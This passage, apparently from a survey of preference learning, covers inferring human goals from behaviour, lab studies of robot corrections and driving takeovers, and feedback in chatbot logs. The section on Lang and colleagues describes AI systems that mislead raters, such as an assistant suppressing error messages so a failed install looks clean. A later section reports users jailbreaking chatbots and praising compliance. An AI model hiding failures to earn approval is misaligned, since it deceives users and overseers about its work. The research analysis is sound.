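The robot could also ask questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. If the robot sees someone making coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself. Because the robot benefits from learning the reward, it has a reason to ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does. The person has a reason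 to teach the robot, even if that means making coffee more slowly than usual.

Their office-supplies example shows why a good teacher may deliberately act less than perfectly. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Acting alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects people to act this way would infer from two staples only that a paperclip is worth less than 0.5. Its average guess for a paperclip's value would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot concludes that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

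Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated robots learning to navigate a grid under 500 randomly chosen rewards. The robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teacher also visited other good spots. But the teacher was an algorithm designed around how the robot learned, and few users know how their chatbot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the person and the robot have coordinated their strategies in advance, and they leave open how this would happen. A mismatch could lead a program to learn the wrong preference. If a user writes "Never use bullet points again" to make sure the program learns the lesson, a program that treats this as an ordinary remark may stop using them even in shopping lists.

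The game also assumes that people know what they want, which a newcomer to a coding tool may not. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) analyses people whose choices improve until their average result is about as good as if they had known the best choice from the start. In general, an observer can learn only which action these people prefer in each situation, not how they rank the others. Better guarantees require stronger assumptions, such as that people follow the formula with β even while learning.

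### Goals and biases can produce the same behaviour

The robot in the corridor assumed that people tend to do what serves them. But perhaps this person pushed it because robots startle them, and on reflection would have wanted it to hurry through. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes every bias and bad habit. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

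Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer can't rule out such planners by preferring simple explanations, even if the planners seem contrived. In one very simple explanation, the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, they want to do exactly what they do. A third takes any sensible account of the person and reverses both their goals and how they choose, so that they want the opposite of what we thought and reliably choose what they want least. The two reversals add almost nothing to the length of the description, so an observer can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

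More data wouldn't solve this, since the argument holds even for an observer with complete knowledge of the person's behaviour and environment. It does rely on measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program in a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to contain so much detail about human bias. The double reversal is a problem even if this conjecture is false.

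The result only rules out learning goals from behaviour without any assumptions about rationality, and researchers are free to make such assumptions. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation, and that researchers could build some of these into machines. The formula with β is one such assumption. It excludes the opposite reward because it makes good choices more likely than bad ones. But it treats mistakes as random, so a person who makes the same mistake every day will look like someone who wants the result.

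*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower case, in which the user chooses sensibly but misperceives results. Suppose a programmer uses a coding assistant whose suggestions work half the time, and mistakes 40% of the failures for successes. The assistant will seem to work 70% of the time (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). An unbiased programmer whose assistant really did work 70% of the time would make the same choices, if both started with the same expectations and learned in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that in such cases a program given only the choices can do no better than chance at identifying the biased user.

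One proposed test is for the system to deliberately make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias, who explains away bad results from a trusted option, will keep choosing it. The test can't detect a user who recognises every failure but overlooks some successes, because that user sees the deliberate failures just as an unbiased user does. It is also unappealing to run on customers, because they want working code.

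This limit applies to annotation too. When Anthropic's crowdworkers picked answers with dead web links, their choices alone didn't show whether they liked the look of links or believed the links worked. Questions with known answers can expose mistakes, but someone first has to decide which answers are right.

### People cannot react to what they do not see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that people see everything the system does. In their model, a person sees part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses the behaviour that seems better given that belief. If the developer trains on these choices as though the person had seen everything, the system learns to behave in ways that look good to the person.

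Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs graphics software on a user's computer. It can run the installation normally, in which case a failure produces an error message, or it can suppress errors. If the user isn't suspicious enough of a clean log, suppressing errors gets better ratings. They call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system makes people overestimate it more and so appears to do better. They also define overjustification, in which the system sacrifices real value so that people underestimate it less. For instance, an assistant may fill the log with detail that the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work.

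They prove that these two failures are hard to avoid. Suppose what the person sees depends in a fixed way on what happened, and the developer has unlimited comparisons. If no behaviour both looks best and is best, the trained system must show at least one of the two failures compared with the truly best behaviour. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. For example, a robot trained on pushes in a corridor could learn to squeeze past people only from behind, where they can't see it coming.

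One remedy is to model what the person saw and believed. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated person in four small test cases. Training that accounted for the person's beliefs found the best behaviour in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because even a perfect model of the person's beliefs left the reward ambiguous. In that test case, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no set of ratings can show how much the user would mind the suppression.

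In practice, nobody knows people's beliefs exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the reward. A developer could also pay for a few expensive judgements from people who see everything, or let people question the system about what it did. Questioning works only if the system answers truthfully, and nobody has a general method for ensuring that.

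Annotation has this problem just as much, since the proof concerns annotators' comparisons, and Lang and colleagues extend it to DPO. But annotators and users miss different things. A company can give an annotator the full log, an hour to read it and a machine to test the software on. A user usually has none of these, but will eventually find out whether the software works. By then the user may already have given a thumbs-up. Researchers can reproduce this order of events with simulated users.

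### Momentary choices can conflict with considered wishes

Even someone who has complete information and no false beliefs may do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes someone will take it away.

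Their model divides a user of an online platform into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and gives up W by not doing something else. Its interest continues after each item with probability q. But with probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The user may therefore stay after the reflective self has had enough. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

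session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The p term lengthens the session but reduces the benefit. The table shows what happens when v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Interest lasts longer (q = 0.83, p = 0) | 6 items | 3.0 |
| More impulsive appeal (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 6 items | 1.5 |
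| Longest sessions from impulsive appeal (q = 0.8, p = 0.71) | 7.5 items | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would see the same improvement in the second and third rows, though one change helped the user and the other hurt them. If it kept increasing the impulsive appeal, sessions would lengthen until the user's benefit fell to zero. Past that point the user would quit, apparently without warning. This can happen even if the company isn't greedy, since the platform in the model is trying to make its users happy.

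The conclusion depends on treating the reflective self's wishes as the real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann say that normative assumptions like this are unavoidable, but this one can be wrong, since some people plan evenings of self-improvement that they wouldn't enjoy. Engagement can also be a good guide to happiness. If nothing in the table had impulsive appeal, longer sessions would mean happier users, just as, in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, a host can safely refill a bowl of salad. They suggest that platforms learn which of their content has the impulsive appeal of crisps by collecting even a little data beyond behaviour during sessions. For example, platforms could ask users the next day whether the visit was worthwhile.

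Annotation suffers less from this conflict, because annotators work through a queue that someone else chose and a developer can tell them to judge what would serve the user in the long run. But a polished answer can still mislead them at first glance, especially when they are paid per task. They also have to guess what the user will value later. A student who asks a chatbot for the solution to an exercise may wish next week that they had worked it out themselves, and an annotator who sees only the request can't tell whether this student will.

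## Laboratory studies: people who correct, interrupt or react to a machine

The same behaviour can fit several goals, so outside a laboratory it is hard to tell whether a machine has correctly inferred what someone wants. In a laboratory, researchers can give people a goal, such as keeping a cup upright, and check whether the machine infers it from their reactions. They can also measure how much effort it takes to teach the machine.

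### Approval keys and pushes on a robot arm

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person trains a program by watching it play a game and pressing one key to approve of what it does or another to disapprove. The program learns to predict how much approval each possible action would get, and takes the action with the highest prediction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has to work out which of many earlier actions led to a reward. TAMER leaves that to the trainer, who can see that a badly placed Tetris block will cause trouble later and disapprove at once.

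Fast games make it harder to tell which action a key press refers to. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain momentum, the program acts about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed that each press referred to something that happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, and divided the credit among the actions in that window. When the trainer presses nothing, TAMER learns nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or already be satisfied.

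Nine people used approval to train Tetris programs, and 19 used it to train Mountain Car programs. At least a quarter of each group could not program a computer. Knox and Stone's instructions allowed the Tetris trainers about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the experiment. By the third game after practice, the Tetris programs cleared an average of 66 lines per game. A standard reinforcement learning method that Knox and Stone tried cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. However, the best published methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games without a trainer. Most trainers gave up by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further.

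*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended TAMER by replacing its simple model with a deep neural network that could learn from the pixels on a screen. The network first learned to compress screen images without human help, then reused the trainer's stored key presses during training. After 15 minutes of feedback, it played the Atari game Bowling better than people did, and often better than its own trainer.

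Keeping trainers' attention remained a problem. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which Knox and colleagues made a program play worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The trainers gave more feedback, but the program performed less well. A developer who rewarded a system for the amount of feedback it received could accidentally train it to perform worse when feedback slowed down.

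Pushing a robot provides more information than a key press, because a push has a direction. Robots have traditionally treated pushes as disturbances, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead used each push to change what the robot was trying to do. Their robot scored paths by adding up features, such as the cup's height above the table, each multiplied by a weight. After a push, it estimated the path the person wanted and updated each weight:

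new weight = old weight + α × (feature total on the wanted path − feature total on the planned path)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose the weight on height starts at 0, α is 0.01, and a downward push reduces the total for height from 400 to 300. The new weight is −1, so the robot penalizes height and immediately plans a lower path for the rest of the task.

Ten people from Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, tried this on three tasks in which an arm carried a cup. They had to get the robot to hold the cup upright, keep it close to the table, or steer it around a laptop. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that returned to its original path. With the learning robot, they pushed less hard and for less time, and the arm's path came closer to the target. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood them, they gave the learning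 robot 5.1 and the other 1.7. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

The experiment made the robot's inference easier than it would be in a kitchen. Bajcsy and colleagues chose the target path and showed it to the participants, and the robot had only two features to consider, its speed and the one that mattered for the task. With more features, the robot can learn the wrong preference from a push. Someone who pushes a cup down may also bring it closer to the laptop, and the update rule would treat both changes as intended. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, therefore treated corrections as imperfect and tried to reduce such unintended learning.

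A person may also need more than one push to show a robot what they want. To guide a robot's arm around a vase, for example, they may push it left and then right. A robot that learns from each push separately may treat the second as cancelling the first, although together they show a path around the vase. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore interprets the pushes as a connected series. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines pushes with demonstrations and comparisons. Earlier methods for combining them needed either a separate reinforcement learning stage or advance information about the tasks a person might have in mind.

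### Taking over from a driving program

A push adjusts what a machine is doing, while a takeover temporarily replaces it. The simplest way to learn from takeovers is to copy what the human did in the situations where they took control. But a good supervisor takes control early. If a simulated car drifts towards a parked truck and the human steers away in good time, the program learns what to do at a safe distance but gets no example of what to do when the truck is closer. If it drifts again and corrects too late, the human has to take over again.

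Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with predictions. Their method, PPL, works as follows:

1. About once a second, the program proposes a command for steering and acceleration. A short simulation calculates where the car would go if it held that command for the next ten steps. The screen shows this path as dots, which are green if the path is safe and red if it leads to a collision.
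2. The human either lets the car continue or takes over with a game controller for the next ten steps.
3. At each step of a takeover, the program records the human's command and the command it would have given itself. It also predicts where its own command would have taken the car over the next four steps.
4. For the current position and each of the four predicted ones, the program stores a preference for the human's command over its own.

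A takeover of ten steps thus produces ten examples to copy and 50 preference pairs. Training makes the human's commands more probable in the positions where the human gave them. It also applies this penalty to every preference pair:

penalty = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log P(human's command) − log P(program's command)))))

P is the probability the policy gives to a command in that position, and β is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β × log P as the score. It resembles DPO without the starting model. Cai and colleagues found that DPO worked about as well but needed a starting model trained on 10,000 steps of expert driving.

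The method saves the supervisor time in two ways. The dots show trouble coming, so the supervisor doesn't have to imagine where the car will go. One takeover also teaches the program about several nearby positions, so the supervisor should have to correct the same mistake less often.

The preferences for predicted positions are guesses, however. The human never saw the car in those positions, and a command that is right now may be wrong shortly afterwards. Steering hard left avoids the truck, but continuing to steer hard left takes the car off the road. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the program can be than the human, which depends on both sides of this trade-off:

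performance gap = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

The term δ_dist measures how much the positions in the preference data differ from those the program reaches when it drives alone. Predicting further ahead reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref, the error from assuming that the human's command would still be right. The remaining term, ε, is the error left after training. In the driving experiments, predicting four steps ahead worked best, and longer predictions eventually made the program worse.

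Cai and colleagues had five university students with driving licences and video game experience supervise the training. The students first practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. Each interactive method then had 10,000 training steps in a driving simulator with heavy traffic. The researchers tested the resulting programs on new routes without human help.

| Training method | Steps driven by a human | Successful test drives |
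|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP, an earlier method that learns from takeovers | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger, in which the program asks for help | 3,200 | 45% |
| Copying recorded human driving | 20,000 | 0% |

The human drivers succeeded 95% of the time. Training with PPL took 12 minutes, which would cost $6 at the $30 an hour assumed earlier for generalist annotators. The students drove about 40% fewer steps than with PVP, but they still had to watch throughout. Cai and colleagues argue that the dots also reduce mental effort, although they measured effort only by how much people drove.

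To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers tested the method with parts removed, using a trained neural network in place of the human supervisor. The full method succeeded in 81% of test drives, compared with 42% without the preference pairs and 4% without copying the expert's commands. The preferences helped a great deal, but only in combination with ordinary demonstrations.

A neural network also supervised two simulated robot-arm tasks, and the amount of expert control that PPL saved differed greatly between them. In wiping a whiteboard, PPL reached 80% success with 200 steps of expert control, while PVP reached 58% with 2,300. In fitting a metal ring over a cylinder, PPL reached 51% with 48,000 steps, while PVP reached 35% with 49,000.

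All of these experiments took place in simulation, and the method assumes that the expert always knows the best action and performs it accurately. Real supervisors sometimes panic, and if one swerves too hard for a second, PPL turns the mistake into as many as 50 wrong preferences. The researchers told the students to put safety first and then guide the car towards their own driving style, but measured mainly whether it reached its destination. The results therefore don't show whether the program would learn a personal preference, such as keeping well back from the car in front.

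### Robots among pedestrians

When Cai and colleagues tested PPL with a simpler predictor that treats all other traffic as stationary, the success rate fell only from 81% to 78%. But PPL's predictions would be harder to make in a crowd. Pedestrians respond to a robot within a second or two, so where they go depends partly on what it does.

*RANGER* (2026) describes a navigation system whose final training stage uses simulated pedestrians. Their behaviour does not fully reflect how people respond to a robot. The system passed people in a narrow corridor with at least 0.53 metres to spare. However, engineers wrote the objectives for each of its skills by hand, and the paper leaves learning social norms from human behaviour to future work, so the robot has no way to learn from a pedestrian who steps aside in annoyance.

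Robots can learn some things during use without asking anyone. In Karnan's off-road experiments, an operator ranked familiar surfaces, for example pavement above grass and grass above bushes. When the robot met a new surface, such as pebbles, it compared how the ground felt with surfaces it knew. If pebbles felt most like concrete, the robot gave them the same rank as concrete and learned to recognise them by sight. This saves the operator from ranking every surface, but it can fail when people want similar-feeling surfaces treated differently. For example, a flower bed may feel much like a lawn to the robot.

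In a separate test, a robot trained to recognise terrain completed a three-mile trail with two manual interventions. Karnan reports these interventions as a measure of the robot's performance, while PPL would also have used them to train the robot.

### Faces, eyes and mouse movements

Pressing a key, pushing an arm and taking over all require effort, but people also react without meaning to teach. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* had replaced TAMER's keys with facial expressions, but the researchers asked the trainers to teach with their faces. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

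Seventeen participants watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid them in proportion to the taxi's points so that the participants would care how it drove. A neural network then learned to predict the points from head movements and facial muscles, using video from just before and after each event. Its input didn't include the game, so the researchers could try it on other tasks.

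Even people found these faces hard to read, since a smile can express frustration as well as pleasure. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the game's objects disguised and tried to rank the three types of event from best to worst. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is chance and −1 is the reverse order, they averaged 0.21, and only one did significantly better than chance. The trained network did significantly better than chance on new recordings of the same participants.

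Cui and colleagues then let the taxi learn live from ten new people's faces. It earned more than a randomly driving taxi in nine of ten sessions, and in seven it came to favour a ranking that led to the best driving. But random driving is easy to beat, and a comparison with TAMER's keys would have shown how much information is lost by reading faces instead of asking for approval.

The researchers also adapted the network to a physical robot sorting rubbish. When they averaged the reactions of 14 people, the network's ranking of eight robot movements scored 0.70 on the same scale. Facial reactions may therefore be more useful for finding out what a group thinks than what one person wants.

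Chatbot users are rarely filmed, but most of those on computers use a mouse. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, built a dataset called IFLLM from 1,336 question-and-answer interactions with 59 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers chose topics from Wikipedia and asked chatbots at least three questions about each. A website recorded their mouse movements and, through a webcam, their gaze about ten times a second. It showed them either one answer at a time or two side by side, and they had to rate the answers or say which they preferred.

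The researchers trained a model on the side-by-side choices to predict preferences from measurements such as reading time and how far down an answer the worker got. They then used its predictions in place of human labels to train eight small language models with DPO. GPT-4.1 mini rated the language models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| Source of preference labels | Correct predictions | Gain in answer rating |
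|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Text and gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Text and mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Text, gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated choices | not applicable | 0.11 |

Mouse movements are informative partly because people have to scroll through long answers, which shows how far they have read. With short answers, people often leave the mouse still, and gaze matters more. The accuracy figures for models that use gaze or mouse data are probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements from all the data, including the test data. Without this selection, the model that combined all three sources was right 61% of the time.

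The last row of the table is surprising because the mouse model learned from the workers' stated choices, yet its predictions were better training labels than the choices themselves. One likely reason is that the model also estimated its confidence, and the training method gave confident predictions more weight. The workers' choices came without confidence estimates, so Chang and colleagues used a different version of DPO for them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that mouse data reveals preferences better than asking does. Adding gaze data improved the predictions but reduced the gain from training, and Chang and colleagues suspect that noise in the webcam data was the cause.

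These measurements also worked better for comparing answers than for grading them. When workers saw one answer at a time, the model explained only about 5% of the variation in their ratings from 1 to 5. The model cannot replace an ordinary reward model in the last stage of RLHF, because it needs a record of someone reading each answer it scores.

In ordinary use, people would provide mouse movements without any effort, but to learn what the movements meant, the researchers still had to pay people to state their preferences. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that recording mouse movements without permission would invade people's privacy. Reading time may also mean something different outside the study. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and judge every answer, while an ordinary user may linger on an answer because it is confusing.

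### Limits of short sessions with willing participants

In most of these studies, the researchers decided what people should want, which made success easy to measure but removed the hardest part of the problem, working out what people want. Bajcsy and colleagues knew that a push towards the table was a request for a lower cup because they had asked participants to lower it. At home, the same push might come from someone reaching for the salt. IFLLM comes closer to studying people's own preferences, but Chang and colleagues deliberately offered topics that the workers had heard of but did not know well. These workers could say which answer they preferred, but may not have noticed when it was wrong.

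The participants also paid attention, because watching the machine was their job for the session. Cui and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory are usually busy with other tasks. Someone who frowns near a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may be reacting to a bill they are reading rather than to the robot.

Small samples can easily miss people who react in unusual ways. If one person in ten pushes, steers or frowns in a way that causes the machine to learn the wrong thing, a study with ten randomly chosen participants has a 35% chance of including no such person (0.9¹⁰), and a study with five has a 59% chance. The participants in these studies weren't randomly chosen. The five drivers were students aged 20 to 30 who played video games, and they may have found the controller and the coloured dots easier to use than most people would.

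Finally, a session that lasts minutes gives people little time to change how they teach. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, in which case the same key press would mean something different a month later. People may also learn to exploit the system. Cui and colleagues warn that someone who knows a robot adapts to their reactions could fake those reactions. For example, a hospital visitor in a hurry might learn to scowl to make a robot move aside, even if it then blocks a nurse.

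## Conversation logs: how often users give feedback and whether it helps

Users in conversation logs, unlike most laboratory participants, are pursuing their own goals, which nobody wrote down. So researchers have to judge from the text alone whether an answer satisfied the user.

### Two free chatbots and their users

Companies with popular assistants rarely publish their users' conversations, so most public research relies on two logs that academics collected by offering free access to chatbots. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from public web pages. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree to let the researchers publish what they typed. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations from the website that runs Chatbot Arena, where visitors could compare two models or chat with one.

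| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1.04 million | 1 million |
| Internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models, about half of it Vicuna-13B |
| User messages per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average user message, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 296 | 70 |
| Share in English | 53% | 78% |

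In a sample of WildChat users' opening requests in English, 62% asked for creative writing or similar assistance and 7% for code. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the largest group of topics is coding and software. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both logs, reports a cluster of WildChat users who wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted some of the near-identical prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

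Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, treat LMSYS-Chat-1M as a record of people evaluating models and WildChat as closer to everyday use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) likewise describes the LMSYS conversations as users probing and comparing models. This characterization is probably too broad. The log includes ordinary chats with one model, and Vicuna-13B appears far more often than any other model because it was the site's default. Still, someone testing a chatbot may complain just to see how it responds.

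Neither log represents the general public. Zhao and colleagues hosted their chatbots on Hugging Face, a website used mainly by AI developers, and suspect that anonymity attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own name. The logs are also old. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in its later traffic. To avoid activity that wasn't genuine conversation, it uses only the conversations from before September 2024. Public evidence about how people react to chatbots therefore mostly concerns models from 2023 and 2024.

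### Counting reactions

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts users' reactions into five types. One author read the first 300 LMSYS conversations with more than one user message. Of the 223 that were in English and not offensive, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in total.

| Type of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
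| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and saying how to fix it | "No. I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without a fix | "You're wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 9 |

Liu and colleagues adopted the same five types, but call them implicit where Don-Yehiya and colleagues call them explicit.

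Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. It classified 26.51% as retries with feedback, 4.77% as retries without feedback, 1.25% as praise, 27.07% as opening requests and 40.40% as new requests. Retries with feedback made up 36% of messages when opening requests, which can't contain feedback on an answer, were excluded. After the fifth turn, the figure was 83%, so users who continue that long are mostly trying to get the model to do something it hasn't yet done properly.

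Other counts are far lower. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the WildFeedback dataset, whose creators found feedback in only 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Much of the gap comes from which conversations each team includes in the total. About 59% of WildChat conversations have only one user message, so they can't contain a reaction to the model's reply. Jin and colleagues left these out.

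The 26.51% is probably too high as a measure of dissatisfaction. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o two of the user's requests but not the answer between them, so its judgment of whether the second was a reaction to that answer was a guess. In one example they count as a retry with feedback, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it. The user may have been happy with the first answer and curious to know more.

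To get a more reliable estimate, Liu and colleagues labelled by hand every user message after the first in 75 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. These rates are much higher than GPT-4o's, but 34 conversations are too few to be conclusive, and a handful of long ones supply most of the later messages. The LMSYS figures are even less informative because Liu and colleagues reused the conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, which guaranteed a high rate.

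Users may make more corrections when they work with AI agents, which run commands and edit files for them. According to *PersonaForge* (2026), users pointed out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn agent sessions. It identified these corrections using a list of words and phrases, so the figure misses complaints worded differently. By far the most common complaint was that the agent had lost track of the context (about 7,000 cases), followed by complaints that it had taken the wrong approach (2,100). Only 316 were about invented information, perhaps because users don't always notice it.

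Even when people give feedback, it is often too vague to act on, such as "The flow is not natural". Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users to find out why. They concluded that people lacked common ground with the system, couldn't easily verify its answers, and had trouble putting their objections into words or making them informative enough. They then built an interface with six features meant to help users give feedback, and 20 people who tried it gave more and better feedback than they did in ChatGPT. So the shortage of useful feedback is partly due to interface design, and developers could reduce it.

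### Programs that look for feedback

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the language model Mixtral to find the feedback. They first tested it on conversations they had labelled by hand, which contained 101 real cases of feedback. Mixtral flagged 134 passages, and 58 of them matched real cases. That is a precision of 43% (the share of flagged passages that were right) and a recall of 58% (the share of real cases it found). Mixtral then found 173,859 examples in the whole LMSYS log. At the same precision, about 75,000 of these would be genuine, though the researchers thought many of the apparent mistakes were debatable.

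Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a better prompt with worked examples. When it had to label every message in their hand-labelled conversations, its precision was 61% and its recall 36%, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback. It chose the correct label from six options (the five feedback types plus "no feedback") 49% of the time.

Newer models would probably do better, but even people disagree about the right labels. When two members of Liu's team labelled the same conversations using the six labels, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If careful readers can't always tell a complaint from a new request, some of the labels a developer trains on will be guesses.

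### Users who say nothing and users who say thanks

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations and found them in 63%. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Most often the user left. In other cases, the user accepted a wrong answer that the model had given with complete confidence, or the model answered a slightly different question and the mismatch went unnoticed.

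Some of this silence is unavoidable, because 63% of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were silent. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the opening requests. These models failed much less often, but their failures were still mostly silent. That last result is weak evidence about users, because they never saw the new answers and couldn't have objected to them.

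Treating silence as approval would therefore reward many bad answers, especially confident and plausible ones.

Praise can mislead too, because some users praise a model for doing what it shouldn't. Liu and colleagues compared requests that led to praise with randomly chosen ones, using samples of 1,000 from each log. In both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users were trying to "jailbreak" the model (talk it out of its safety training) and used praise to coax it further. They rewarded the model on purpose, much as Knox and Stone's trainers did with the approval key, but for behaviour the developer was trying to prevent.

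A few persistent users can supply a lot of this material. Zhao and colleagues found that 211 WildChat users sent the same prompt for obtaining explicit stories 3,903 times in total, and that it worked 62% of the time. A model trained to repeat responses that received thanks would learn from such users to comply more often.

Praise can still be useful, however. Liu and colleagues also scored requests on seven qualities, such as how specific and complex they were. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, requests that led to praise scored 0.18 on average, well below the 0.31 of random requests. In WildChat they scored 0.33, slightly above random requests, and some of the praise there may be for good answers to demanding requests. A developer could remove harmful conversations first and learn from the rest, but praise makes up only 1.25% of messages.

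Complaints seem less affected by attempts to misuse the model. If they came mainly from users whose requests the model had refused, refusals should be more common among the answers that drew complaints. Liu and colleagues found refusals in fewer than 3% of answers, whether or not the user complained.

### Does a complaint help a model write a better answer?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on the feedback they extracted improved several models. Liu and colleagues asked more narrowly whether a model benefits from having the content of a complaint as well as the fact that someone complained.

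From each log, they took 1,000 answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each. For the fresh answer, GPT-4o-mini was given only the user's request. For the informed rewrite, it was also given the original answer and the complaint. A reward model then scored the competing answers, once with the complaint included in its input and once without.

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown to scorer | LMSYS, not shown | WildChat, shown | WildChat, not shown |
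|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer beats original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Informed rewrite beats original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Informed rewrite beats fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

The figures in the "not shown" columns are low because the scorer lacks the context that explains the rewrite. Suppose a user asks for a packing list, then complains that it doesn't suit their trip to Iceland. The informed rewrite adds thermal underwear, but a scorer that is not given the destination has no reason to favor this addition and will prefer the ordinary list.

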